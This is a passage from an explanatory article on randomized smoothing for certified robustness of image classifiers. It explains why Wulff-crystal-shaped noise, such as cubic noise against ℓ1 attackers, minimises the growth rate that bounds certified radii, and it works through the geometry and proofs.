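# Choosing the best smoothing noise for a given norm: Wulff crystals and level sets

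## What smoothing noise does and what makes one noise better than another

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. When the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change below a certain size can overturn it. That size depends on the noise. Gaussian noise (the bell curve) is the usual choice, but other noises do better for some ways of measuring a change, and for a while researchers worked out each case from scratch. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) gave a general answer in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. In a precise but limited sense, the best noise has the shape of a Wulff crystal, a figure from crystal physics that one can construct for each way of measuring a change.

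### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Many defences seemed to work, but stronger attacks later broke most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the prediction. Proving this directly for a large neural network is hard because it requires reasoning about the network's internals. Smoothing avoids this difficulty by using a proof that doesn't depend on them.

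The base classifier, f, is the original model, and δ is random noise drawn from a distribution q. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f gives most often to x + δ. The certificate uses only one fact about f, the correct-class probability ρ, which is the probability that f gives the correct class to x + δ.

One number can be enough, however erratic f is, because smoothing limits how much a small change to the input can change the vote. The smoothed classifier classifies x by applying f to a cloud of noisy points around it. When an attacker replaces x with x + v, the cloud moves by v. If v is short compared with the cloud's width, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. At any given point, f gives the same answer whichever cloud the point came from, so only the parts that do not overlap can change the vote.

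For example, suppose the noise is one-dimensional and uniform between −1 and 1, and ρ = 0.9. Moving the input by 0.4 shifts the noise off a fifth of its original interval. At worst, every vote in the lost fifth was correct and every vote in the newly covered fifth is wrong, so the correct class's share falls from 0.9 to 0.7, which is still a majority. A move of 0.8 could reduce the share to exactly 0.5, where the correct class is no longer guaranteed to win. The certified radius R, the distance within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps its prediction, is therefore 0.8.

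This reasoning only works if ρ is above one half. With many classes, the correct class might win with a smaller ρ, but in practice implementations assume that the runner-up could have all of the remaining 1 − ρ.

We cannot compute ρ exactly for a neural network, so we estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its probability, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the lower bound on ρ is only about 0.99993, which caps the certifiable radius. *LipNeXt* (2026), which argues for deterministic certificates, counts both the remaining chance of error and the thousands of network runs per image as basic limitations of smoothing.

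The votes also have to come from the full noise distribution. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies. If nine tenths of the remaining copies vote for one class, its observed share is 0.9, but the probability that the standard proof controls may be only 0.09.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

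A radius means nothing until one says how to measure distance. The three usual measures are norms, each of which turns a list of changes into a single size:

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes 100 of them by 0.1 each. That perturbation has ℓ1 size 10, ℓ2 size 1 and ℓ∞ size 0.1.

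The unit ball of a norm is the set of all changes of size at most 1. In two dimensions the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with corners at distance 1 along the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc that just contains the diamond, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square that just contains the disc. The adversary's ball, B, is the unit ball of the chosen norm, and an adversary with budget r may add any vector in B scaled by r.

The extreme points of B are its vertices, and the worst direction for a tiny shift is always one of them. For the disc, every point on the boundary counts as a vertex.

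Images have far more than two dimensions. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs, consists of d = 3,072 numbers. In 3,072 dimensions, the diamond becomes a cross-polytope with 6,144 vertices, and the square becomes a cube with 2³⁰⁷² vertices. Each corner of that cube is at Euclidean distance √3072, about 55, from the centre, so even a small ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker move an image far in Euclidean distance.

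### The shape and spread of a noise

The noise distribution q also has a shape, given by the level sets of its density, which is high where noise vectors are likely. A level set is the set of points where the density equals some value t, like a contour line on a map, and the superlevel set is the set of points where the density is at least t. Gaussian noise has round level sets. Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially with the ℓ1 norm, has level sets shaped like cross-polytopes. Uniform noise over a cube is the simplest kind of cubic noise, and its only superlevel set is the cube itself. The shape of the level sets and the speed at which the density falls from one to the next can be chosen independently.

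For the overall size of the noise, Yang and colleagues use the noise level σ, the root-mean-square size per coordinate:

σ² = E[‖δ‖₂² / d]

For Gaussian noise, σ is the ordinary standard deviation. For Laplace noise with scale λ, it is √2·λ, and for uniform noise over a cube of half-width λ, it is λ/√3. Uniform noise with σ = 1 therefore extends to about ±1.73 in every coordinate and has zero density beyond that.

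### The worst region

The overlap argument extends to any noise once we know the most that a shift can raise a region's probability. The points where f gives a wrong answer form a region U, which has probability 1 − ρ under noise centered at x. Shifting the noise by v changes that probability. The prediction is safe as long as no region with probability 1 − ρ before the shift can reach one half after it.

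Yang and colleagues study this through very small shifts. Their growth rate Φ(p) is the fastest rate at which a region of probability p can gain probability when the noise moves in the worst direction of B:

Φ(p) = sup over v in B, sup over U with q(U) = p, of the limit of [q(U − rv) − p] / r as r shrinks to 0

Here q(U − rv) is the probability that the noise lands in U after the input has moved by rv. The smaller Φ is, the further an attacker must move the input to raise the probability of a wrong answer to one half, so a good noise has a small Φ. Adding up the distance needed for each small increase in that probability, from 1 − ρ to one half, gives a radius.

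Although U can be any set, a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 gives a way to find the worst one. The worst region has probability 1 − ρ under the noise around x and as much probability as possible under the moved noise. It is built by adding points in order of their likelihood ratio, which is the density under the moved noise divided by the density under the noise around x. The points with the highest ratio go in first, and the region is complete when its probability under the noise around x reaches 1 − ρ. For Gaussian noise, the ratio rises steadily in the direction of v, so the worst region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to v. For uniform noise, the ratio takes only a few values, which *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) works out region by region. As in the one-dimensional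 example, the part of the moved cloud that sticks out adds nothing to the probability under the noise around x, while each point in the overlap adds equally to both probabilities.

The worst region is itself a possible base classifier, so with two classes no method can certify a larger radius from ρ alone. Cohen and colleagues proved this for Gaussian noise, where the perturbations that one can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball, and just outside it some base classifier with the same probabilities fails. Once ρ is given, the radius also depends only on the noise and the norm. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) relies on the same property when it writes the certificate as a function of the probability alone. One can therefore compute the radius for each ρ without training a network, but this doesn't show what ρ will be in practice.

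### Wide noise costs accuracy

Doubling the scale of the noise would double the certified radius if ρ stayed the same. But ρ changes, because as the noise grows it eventually obscures the picture as well as the attacker's change. With enough noise, the smoothed classifier is very robust but useless, because it gives nearly the same answer for every input.

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They trained and tested networks with Gaussian noise at seven values of σ and computed the average certified ℓ2 radius both over all test images, counting misclassified ones as zero, and over only the correctly classified ones.

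| σ | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

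As σ grows, the images that the network still classifies correctly get larger radii, but there are fewer of them. At σ = 3, the two averages together imply that the network gets only about 18% of the images right. The average radius over all images peaks around σ = 0.5 to 1 and then declines. Accuracy also falls unevenly across classes, and at high σ the network gets almost none of its worst class right.

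The same trade-off appears on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues got 67% ordinary accuracy and could certify 49% of images at ℓ2 radius 0.5. To certify more than a few images at radius 3, they needed σ = 1, where ordinary accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy 12%. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) describes smoothing in general as a trade-off in which more dispersed noise improves the certificate but risks lowering test accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev argue in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that no single σ does well at both small and large radii, and they choose σ separately for each input.

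### Equal spread is a choice

Widening any noise makes it look better, so a fair comparison has to hold the spread equal. Yang and colleagues do this in three ways.

For their main theorem, they fix volume by comparing level-equivalent densities, meaning densities whose superlevel sets have the same volume at every height. Each contour can change shape, for example from a ball to a cube, but it must enclose the same volume. This is the natural constraint mathematically, because the classical theorems about crystals also fix volume. In their experiments they mostly fix σ, which is easy to compute for any noise and fairly comparable across noises.

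In high dimensions, a uniform cube has a σ about 19% larger than a uniform ball of the same volume. Comparing them at equal volume therefore gives the cube wider noise, and part of any lead it shows will disappear at equal σ.

The remaining option is to match noises by how well a network classifies under them. This is closest to what a user cares about, since wide noise lowers accuracy. But the answer depends on the network, so a general theorem seems hard to prove. At the same σ, a plain fully connected network learned equally well under Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, while convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, did better under uniform noise.

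*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) assesses smoothing noise by how large it must be to certify a given level of robustness. By this measure, Gaussian noise is suitable for ℓ2 and, in a result the paper describes as surprising, for ℓ∞.

None of these criteria is neutral, so a ranking is more trustworthy when it holds under more than one of them. For ℓ1, the cube mostly stays ahead when the criterion changes.

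### The order of discovery

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantees in 2018, for Gaussian noise in ℓ2 and Laplace noise in ℓ1. They used inequalities from differential privacy, the mathematics of publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Li and colleagues then improved the ℓ2 bound with tools from information theory, but the smoothed classifier was always more robust than either result could show. In February 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for Gaussian noise and remarked that other noises might suit other norms.

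In June of that year, Lee and colleagues derived the ℓ1 radius for uniform noise over a cube, but only as a warm-up, and they called it "inadequate" because it can never exceed the cube's half-width. In September Teng, with two of the same authors, gave the exact ℓ1 radius for Laplace noise, which became the standard noise for ℓ1. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, point out that Yang and colleagues supplied both a theoretical reason to prefer uniform noise and the first experiments with it, in which it clearly beat Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues also recovered the earlier Gaussian, Laplace and uniform radii as special cases of one method.

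This work is now dated, and its accuracy figures have been surpassed. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certifies 82.0% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ1 radius 1, against 38.8% for Teng's method. Both use Laplace noise, but the newer method calculates the effect of the noise through a locally linearised version of the network, so its gain doesn't show which noise is best. As of 2025–26, smoothing is still the most widely used way to certify large networks with a probabilistic guarantee, according to Sun and colleagues. Most of that work uses Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm.

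## Scoring a noise shape by how much of it a small shift uncovers

To isolate the effect of shape, take noise that is uniform over a set S of volume 1. The density is then 1 inside S and 0 outside, so two such noises can differ only in shape. Yang and colleagues begin their theory with this case, where the growth rate Φ reduces to a geometric quantity that one can often work out by hand.

### What the worst region gains

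Because S has volume 1, the probability of a region is the volume of the part of it that lies inside S. When an attacker moves the input by v, the noise region S also shifts by v, to S + v. The region U of wrong answers has probability p = 1 − ρ before the move.

Its new probability is the volume of the part of U inside S + v. The piece of this part that also lies in S has volume at most p, because S contains no more of U than that. The rest lies in (S + v) \ S, the set of points in S + v but not in S, so its volume is at most Vol((S + v) \ S).

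Some region reaches this bound. It consists of everything outside S and a volume p taken from the overlap of S and S + v. If the overlap is too small to supply it, U can contain the whole of S + v and its probability rises to 1. So the worst region ends up with probability

min(1, p + Vol((S + v) \ S)).

Since S and S + v have equal volumes, shifting S by v covers as much new volume as it uncovers. The prediction is safe as long as the uncovered volume stays below ρ − 1/2. The argument does not require S to be convex or even connected.

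### From uncovered volume to a shadow

If S is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, a simple formula gives how much a small shift uncovers. We can slice S into thin needles parallel to v, each of which is a single unbroken segment because S is convex. Sliding a needle along its length by a distance t uncovers a piece of length t at its tail, or the whole needle if it is shorter than t.

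The needles stand side by side on the shadow of S, the figure that S would cast on a wall if light shone along v. In d dimensions the shadow has d − 1 dimensions, and "area" here means its (d − 1)-dimensional volume. Adding up the needles gives

uncovered volume ≤ t × area of the shadow,

with the two sides nearly equal when t is small, because few needles are then shorter than t. Bianchi, Gardner and Kiderlen (2010), in *Phase retrieval for characteristic functions of convex bodies and reconstruction from covariograms*, trace this calculation to Matheron's work on random sets and also bound the error. If S contains a ball of radius s and t is at most 2s, the uncovered volume is at least (1 − t/2s)^(d−1) times the right-hand side. For a certificate, though, the upper bound matters more. The shadow formula can overstate the damage from a larger shift, but it never understates it.

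Dividing by the size of the shift and taking the worst direction gives the growth rate:

Φ = max over v in B of ‖v‖₂ × area of the shadow of S along v

For most noises Φ depends on p, but here it is the same for every p between 0 and 1. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its prediction out to a distance of at least (ρ − 1/2)/Φ. Doubling S in every direction halves Φ. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the noise was uniform on an interval of length 2, so Φ was 1/2 and the radius is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8, as before.

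For small shifts, the overlap between a convex body and its shifted copy falls linearly, at a rate that is a norm of the shift, as Haddad, Jiménez and Resende (2026) recall in *A Smooth Covariogram and the Transition Between Projection Bodies*. A norm is convex, and a convex function on a polytope is largest at a vertex, so the worst direction is always a vertex of B. The vertices of the ℓ1 ball are unit steps along the coordinate axes, and opposite steps give the same shadow. Against an ℓ1 attacker, Φ is therefore the largest of the d shadows of S along the axes.

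For larger shifts, too, the overlap is smallest at a vertex, because the d-th root of the overlap volume is a concave function of the shift. Bianchi and colleagues derive this concavity from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality.

### Square, disc and diamond

In two dimensions the shadow is a length, and three shapes of area 1 show how much it can vary:

- A square with sides parallel to the axes has side 1, so its shadow along an axis is 1.
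- A disc has radius 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so its shadow is its diameter, 1.128.
- A diamond whose corners lie at distance a from the centre has area 2a². Area 1 requires a ≈ 0.707, so its shadow, the full diagonal, is 1.414.

The shadow gives only the initial rate, but for these shapes we can also calculate the uncovered area exactly.

| Shape | Φ against ℓ1 | Area uncovered by an axis shift of 0.1 | Axis shift that uncovers 0.4 |
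|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Disc | 1.128 | 0.113 | 0.361 |
| Diamond | 1.414 | 0.136 | 0.319 |

The last column is the exact certified ℓ1 radius at ρ = 0.9. Estimating it from Φ alone gives 0.400, 0.355 and 0.283. These estimates are slightly too low for the disc and the diamond, because their outermost needles are shorter than the shift, but they rank the shapes in the same order.

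The diamond comes last, which is probably not what most people would guess. The ℓ1 attacker's budget is also a diamond, so diamond-shaped noise seems a natural choice because it reaches furthest in the directions where the attacker can go furthest. The square is the same figure turned by 45 degrees, so the whole difference between the two comes from orientation.

Suppose we can tolerate a small uncovered area ε. To first order, the shifts that square noise withstands form the diamond |v₁| + |v₂| ≤ ε, and those that diamond noise withstands form a square, where the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| is at most ε/√2. Both regions have area 2ε², so neither noise is more protective overall. But an ℓ1 attacker's shifts also form a diamond, so square noise withstands all of them up to size ε, while diamond noise withstands all of them only up to 0.707ε. Its protection against diagonal shifts of ℓ1 size up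 to 1.414ε doesn't help, because the attacker can choose an axis shift, which reaches the limit at half that size.

So the noise and the region it protects generally have different shapes. Convex geometry relates them through the projection body. Langharst, Roysdon and Zvavitch (2021), in *General measure extensions of projection bodies*, define a shape's projection body as the figure whose extent in each direction is the area of the shape's shadow in that direction. For small shifts, the protected region is a scaled copy of the projection body's polar, which is narrow where the projection body is wide. For a cube of volume 1, the shadow along a unit vector u has area |u₁| + … + |u_d|, by Cauchy's formula. The growth rate for any shift is therefore its ℓ1 length, and the protected region is a cross-polytope. For small shifts, an ℓ1 attacker facing cubic noise gains nothing by picking one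 direction over another.

Yang and colleagues mention a second natural guess, the dual ball, which for an ℓp attacker is the ℓr ball with 1/r + 1/p = 1. This guess correctly gives the cube for ℓ1 and the Euclidean ball for ℓ2, but it fails for ℓ∞ in three or more dimensions.

### The gap widens with dimension

The calculation for the diamond carries over directly. A cross-polytope with corners at distance a has volume (2a)^d/d!, and its shadow along an axis is the cross-polytope with the same a in one dimension fewer. Setting the volume to 1 gives

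Φ(cross-polytope) = d/(d!)^(1/d),

which tends to e by Stirling's approximation for factorials. For the ball, write κ_d for the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. The shadow of a ball is a ball of the same radius in one dimension fewer, so

Φ(ball) = κ_(d−1)/κ_d^((d−1)/d),

which tends to √e. Yang and colleagues state both limits, along with the cube's value, which is exactly 1 in every dimension. Evaluating the formulas shows how quickly the shapes separate:

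| Dimension | Cube | Ball | Cross-polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.128 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.209 | 1.651 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.420 | 2.208 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.606 | 2.632 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 1.646 | 2.714 |
| Limit | 1 | √e ≈ 1.649 | e ≈ 2.718 |

For an image whose ρ is barely above one half, the ℓ1 radius certified by uniform noise over a cube is thus about 1.65 times the radius certified by a ball of the same volume, and about 2.7 times the radius certified by a cross-polytope of that volume.

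The cross-polytope does so badly, despite reaching so far along the axes, because most of its needles are short. The average needle length is the volume divided by the area of the shadow, so at a fixed volume, a smaller shadow means a longer average needle. At CIFAR-10's dimension, the needle through the centre of the cross-polytope is about 1,130 long, while every needle of the cube has length 1. But more than nine tenths of the cross-polytope's needles are shorter than 1, and the average is 0.37. A small shift cuts the same length from each needle, so the volume it uncovers depends on how many needles there are.

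Yang and colleagues show that the growth rate for a shift v is also a sum over the surface of S, in which a small piece with area A and outward unit normal n contributes A × max(0, n·v). Pieces facing along the shift count in full, pieces facing sideways contribute nothing, and pieces facing backwards are left out because they belong to the other end of the needles.

In 3,072 dimensions, the cube has a surface area of 6,144, against roughly 229 for the ball and 301 for the cross-polytope. The cube is therefore far worse than the other two by total surface. Yet when it moves along an axis, all but two of its 6,144 faces slide along themselves and uncover nothing. The ball has far less surface, but nearly all of it tilts slightly towards every axis.

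Rescaling the shapes to equal σ instead of equal volume doesn't change their order by Φ in high dimensions. The ball's Φ falls from 1.65 times the cube's to √(6/π) ≈ 1.38 times, and the cross-polytope's falls from 2.72 times to √6 ≈ 2.45 times.

### Why no shape beats the cube

The cube beats two competitors, but it may not be optimal, because some other shape might have smaller shadows along all the axes. Making one shadow smaller is easy. A rectangle 2 wide and 1/2 tall still has area 1, and a horizontal shift uncovers it at a rate of only 1/2. But a vertical shift uncovers it at a rate of 2, and the attacker can choose that shift, so its Φ is 2.

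An inequality from 1949 shows that every shape faces this trade-off. Loomis and Whitney, in *An inequality related to the isoperimetric inequality*, proved that an open set in d dimensions with volume m and axis shadows of area m₁, …, m_d satisfies

m^(d−1) ≤ m₁ × m₂ × … × m_d.

In two dimensions this is nearly obvious, since a figure's area cannot exceed its width times its height. For higher dimensions, Loomis and Whitney first turned the claim into a counting problem. They filled the set with N small cubes from a fine grid and let N_j be the number of grid cells in the shadow along axis j. They then proved by induction on the dimension that N^(d−1) ≤ N₁ × … × N_d, which gives the inequality for volumes as the grid gets finer.

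A shorter proof, which *Three tutorial lectures on entropy and counting* (2014) presents, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

1. Pick one of the N cubes at random, each with equal chance. The entropy of its position is log N.
2. Delete coordinate j from the position. The remaining coordinates identify one of the N_j cells in a shadow, so their entropy is at most log N_j.
3. Do this for each j in turn. Every coordinate survives in d − 1 of the d shortened lists. A result known as Shearer's lemma then gives (d − 1) log N ≤ log N₁ + … + log N_d, which is the logarithm of the inequality we want.

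For smoothing noise, we take m = 1. The product of the d axis shadows is then at least 1, so at least one shadow is at least 1. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the input along that axis, so Φ ≥ 1 for every convex S of volume 1. The unit cube attains this bound because all its axis shadows equal 1.

The inequality also holds with equality for every other box with faces parallel to the axes, as *Reverse and dual Loomis-Whitney-type inequalities* (2013) notes. But among such boxes of volume 1, only the cube has Φ = 1, because any other box has a side shorter than 1, and its shadow along that side is larger than 1.

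Dropping convexity doesn't help either. In a set with holes or separate pieces, a needle may break into several segments, and a small shift uncovers the tail of each one. The growth rate is therefore at least the area of the shadow and may be larger. For example, if the unit square is cut into left and right halves that are pulled apart, a small horizontal shift uncovers two vertical strips instead of one. This doubles the rate to 2, although the shadow is still 1. Loomis and Whitney's inequality doesn't assume convexity, so Φ ≥ 1 still holds for such sets.

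This proof works because the worst ℓ1 shifts lie along the coordinate axes, and the inequality controls the shadows along those axes. The worst ℓ∞ shifts point towards the corners of a cube, so the coordinate shadows are not enough for a proof. Yang and colleagues prove a general optimality theorem that covers both cases by averaging the surface formula over all the vertices of B.

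## Constructing the Wulff crystal of a norm

For norms other than ℓ1, we first need a way to find a candidate for the best shape, and Yang and colleagues took one from crystal physics. If we average the volume that a small shift uncovers over all the vertices of B, each piece of the noise region's surface contributes a fixed amount per unit area that depends only on the direction it faces. A crystal's equilibrium shape minimises a surface energy of the same form, and the solution to that problem has been known since around 1900.

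### Crystals and surface energy

A soap bubble is round because every unit of its surface has the same energy, and a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface. In a crystal, the atoms sit on a lattice, so the energy of a surface depends on the angle at which it cuts the lattice. *Equilibrium Shape of Crystals* (Einstein, 2015) illustrates this with a flat model of atoms on a square grid, each bonded to its four nearest neighbours. A cut between two points X apart horizontally and Y apart vertically breaks |X| + |Y| bonds. Per unit length, a cut along the grid breaks one bond and a diagonal cut breaks about 1.41.

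For this crystal, a square aligned with the grid has less total energy than a disc of the same area. At area 1, the square's energy is 4 and the disc's is 4.51. The disc has a shorter perimeter, 3.54 against 4, but much of it runs at an angle to the grid, where the energy per unit length is higher.

Gibbs proposed in the 1870s that a crystal in equilibrium takes the shape with the least surface energy for its volume, and Curie reached the same principle independently in 1885. The Russian crystallographer Wulff then stated that, in this shape, each face's distance from a common centre is proportional to its energy per unit area. He published this rule in Russian in 1895 and in German in 1901. He also attempted a proof, which failed according to Miracle-Sole (1999) in *Interfaces*, though mathematicians often write that he offered none. Wulff guessed formulas for the energy and the volume that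 are wrong even for an ordinary box.

Hilton, Liebmann and von Laue gave correct proofs between 1903 and 1943, but as Einstein explains, they only compared polyhedra whose faces point in the same directions. Dinghas found a more powerful method in 1944, and Herring extended it to convex bodies in general. *Isoperimetric, Sobolev, and eigenvalue inequalities via the Alexandroff-Bakelman-Pucci method* (Cabré, 2015) credits Taylor's papers of the 1970s with the proof for all sets of finite perimeter, which include non-convex shapes and many with rough boundaries. Fonseca and Müller published another proof in 1991, and Brothers and Morgan published one in 1994. Yang and colleagues rely on Brothers and Morgan's proof, whose main accomplishment, according to *Wulff Shape Isoperimetric* (Morgan, 2021), is to show that the minimiser is unique even among sets without smooth boundaries.

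Few real crystals reach this shape, because most grow away from equilibrium. *Wulff shape of equilibrium crystals* (Miracle-Sole, 2013) mentions metal crystals 1 to 10 microns across that took a few days to reach equilibrium. Smoothing uses only the geometry of the shape, so this physical limitation doesn't affect it.

To construct the shape, let τ(n) be the energy per unit area of a surface whose outward unit normal is n. For each n, draw the plane perpendicular to n at distance τ(n) from the centre, and discard everything beyond it. The Wulff crystal is what remains:

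Z = {x : ⟨x, n⟩ ≤ τ(n) for every unit vector n}

Here ⟨x, n⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far x extends in the direction n. Faces with high surface energy lie far from the centre, where the planes of lower-energy faces often cut them off entirely. In the grid model, the four planes along the axes lie at distance 1 and form a square. The diagonal planes lie at distance 1.41 and only touch its corners, so the crystal has no diagonal faces.

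### From the attacker's vertices to an energy

For smoothing noise, the energy has to come from the attacker's norm. As the previous section explained, a small shift v uncovers volume at a rate of A × max(0, ⟨n, v⟩) for a surface piece with area A and normal n. The ball B is symmetric, so its vertices come in pairs v and −v. The piece contributes A|⟨n, v⟩| for one vertex in the pair and nothing for the other, so the average over the pair is half of A|⟨n, v⟩|.

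This suggests a recipe:

1. List the vertices v of B.
2. Let τ(n) be the average of |⟨n, v⟩| over all of them.
3. Construct the crystal Z from τ as above.
4. Rescale Z to the volume we want.

The function τ is a norm when applied to vectors of any length. Z is the unit ball of its dual norm, which is how Yang and colleagues define the crystal.

If B has finitely many vertices, we can build Z by adding line segments instead of drawing planes. The result is a zonotope, which is the set of all points we can get by choosing one point from each segment and adding the choices as vectors. Two segments in different directions give a parallelogram. Adding a third segment that points out of the parallelogram's plane gives a slanted box, and further segments add more faces.

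To see why Z is a zonotope, define the extent of a shape in the direction n as the largest value of ⟨x, n⟩ among its points x. When we add shapes, their extents add. The segment from −v to v has extent |⟨n, v⟩|. If we take this segment for each of the N vertices v, shrink it by a factor of N, and add the results, the extent of the sum is the average of |⟨n, v⟩|, which is τ(n). A closed convex shape is determined by its extents in every direction, so the sum is Z. Opposite vertices give the same segment, so Z is a sum of N/2 different segments, each running from −2v/N to 2v/N.

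A crystal built from more segments is more complicated. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the ℓ1 crystal needs 3,072 segments, while the ℓ∞ crystal needs 2³⁰⁷¹ and is therefore very hard to sample from.

### The crystals of some common norms

For the ℓ1 norm, the vertices are the positive and negative unit vectors along each axis, so τ(n) = (|n₁| + … + |n_d|)/d. In two dimensions this is the energy of the grid model, up to a constant factor. The segments are perpendicular and equally long, and their sum is a cube with side 2/d.

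Some features may be easier for an attacker to change than others. The weighted ℓ1 norm w₁|x₁| + … + w_d|x_d| describes this by giving smaller weights to features that are easier to change. An attacker with budget 1 can move coordinate i by at most 1/w_i, so the vertices of the unit ball lie at distance 1/w_i along the axes. The segments are still perpendicular but have different lengths, and their sum is a box with sides 2/(d·w_i), proportional to how far the attacker can move each coordinate.

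Suppose that in two dimensions the attacker can move the first coordinate by 2 or the second by 1. The crystal of area 1 is a rectangle 1.414 wide and 0.707 high. The rate for a move is its length times the length of the crystal's shadow along that direction, which is 2 × 0.707 = 1.414 for the full horizontal move and 1 × 1.414 = 1.414 for the full vertical move. For a square of area 1, the horizontal move gives a rate of 2.

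For the ℓ2 norm, the average over the whole sphere is the same for every n, so the crystal is a ball. When the energy is constant, Wulff's theorem becomes the ordinary isoperimetric inequality (*Inequalities and counterexamples for functional intrinsic volumes and beyond*, 2024).

For ℓ∞ in two dimensions, the vertices are (±1, ±1), which give two perpendicular diagonal segments of equal length. Their sum is the diamond from the earlier examples, with corners at distance 1 along the axes. The energy gives the same result, since the average of |n₁ + n₂| and |n₁ − n₂| is the larger of |n₁| and |n₂|.

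For the ℓ∞ norm in three dimensions, the eight corners of the cube give four segments along its body diagonals. These segments form six pairs, and each pair spans a rhombus that appears on two opposite sides of the crystal. The crystal therefore has twelve identical rhombic faces, which makes it a rhombic dodecahedron, the natural crystal form of many garnets. Six of its corners lie on the axes at distance 1 from the origin, and the other eight are (±½, ±½, ±½).

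The volume of a zonotope in d dimensions is the sum of the volumes of the slanted boxes spanned by each choice of d of its segments. Here there are four ways to choose three of the four segments, and each choice spans a box of volume ½, so this zonotope has volume 2.

The table compares these crystals with other shapes by their growth rate Φ against an ℓ∞ attacker, with the area or volume scaled to 1.

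| Shape | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cube (square) | 2 | 3 |
| Ball (disc) | 1.596 | 2.094 |
| Cross-polytope (diamond, octahedron) | 1.414 | 2.476 |
| Rhombic dodecahedron | | 1.890 |

Against ℓ∞, the cube is the worst of these shapes, although it is the best against ℓ1. The cross-polytope is the best possible shape in two dimensions, but it is worse than even the ball in three, which is the first case where the dual-ball guess from the previous section fails.

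### Why Wulff's shape has the least energy

The recipe is useful only if Z minimises the energy. *Wulff construction in statistical mechanics and in combinatorics* (Shlosman, 2018) presents a short proof, due to Taylor, that it does. The proof adds a thin layer around a shape S and calculates the layer's volume in two ways.

We make the coat by placing a small copy of the crystal, λZ, at every point of S. The union of these copies is the sum S + λZ. A flat piece of surface with normal n moves outwards by λτ(n), because that is how far λZ extends in the direction n. The coat over that piece therefore has volume λτ(n) times the piece's area. For small λ, the total volume of the coat is about λE(S), where E(S) is the surface energy of S. The corners and edges of a polyhedron add only terms of order λ².

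The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower bound on the same volume. It holds for any two non-empty compact sets in d dimensions:

Vol(S + λZ)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/d) + λ·Vol(Z)^(1/d)

Raising both sides to the power d, subtracting Vol(S), dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to 0 gives

E(S) ≥ d · Vol(Z)^(1/d) · Vol(S)^((d−1)/d).

If S is the crystal itself, coating it makes a larger crystal, (1 + λ)Z. Its volume grows at a rate of d·Vol(Z) at λ = 0, so E(Z) = d·Vol(Z). This equals the lower bound, so no shape of the same volume can have less energy.

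This argument doesn't show that the crystal is the only minimiser, and Shlosman remarks that proving uniqueness takes much more work. *Convex geometric reasoning for crystalline energies* (Stona, 2021) proves the theorem for crystals with finitely many flat faces, such as those of ℓ1 and ℓ∞, using only convex geometry, without the measure theory of the general case.

### Why the crystal is the best uniform noise

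Wulff's theorem is about an average over the attacker's vertices, but an attacker will choose the worst vertex. Yang and colleagues use a symmetry argument to extend the result to the worst vertex for every norm whose unit ball is a polytope with interchangeable vertices. For these norms, the Wulff crystal has the smallest growth rate Φ among all sets of finite perimeter with the same volume, convex or not.

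Write g(S, v) for the rate at which a small shift in the direction v uncovers the set S, so that Φ is the largest value of g(S, v) over B. The proof has four steps:

1. The worst direction is at least as bad as the average. The worst direction is again a vertex, even if S is not convex, and the largest of several numbers is never below their average.
2. The average is a surface energy. By the pairing of v with −v, the average of g(S, v) over the vertices is E(S)/2.
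3. The crystal minimises this energy. By Wulff's theorem, no set of the same volume has a smaller average rate.
4. For the crystal, the worst rate equals the average. The vertices are interchangeable and the crystal looks the same from each of them, so g(Z, v) has the same value at every vertex.

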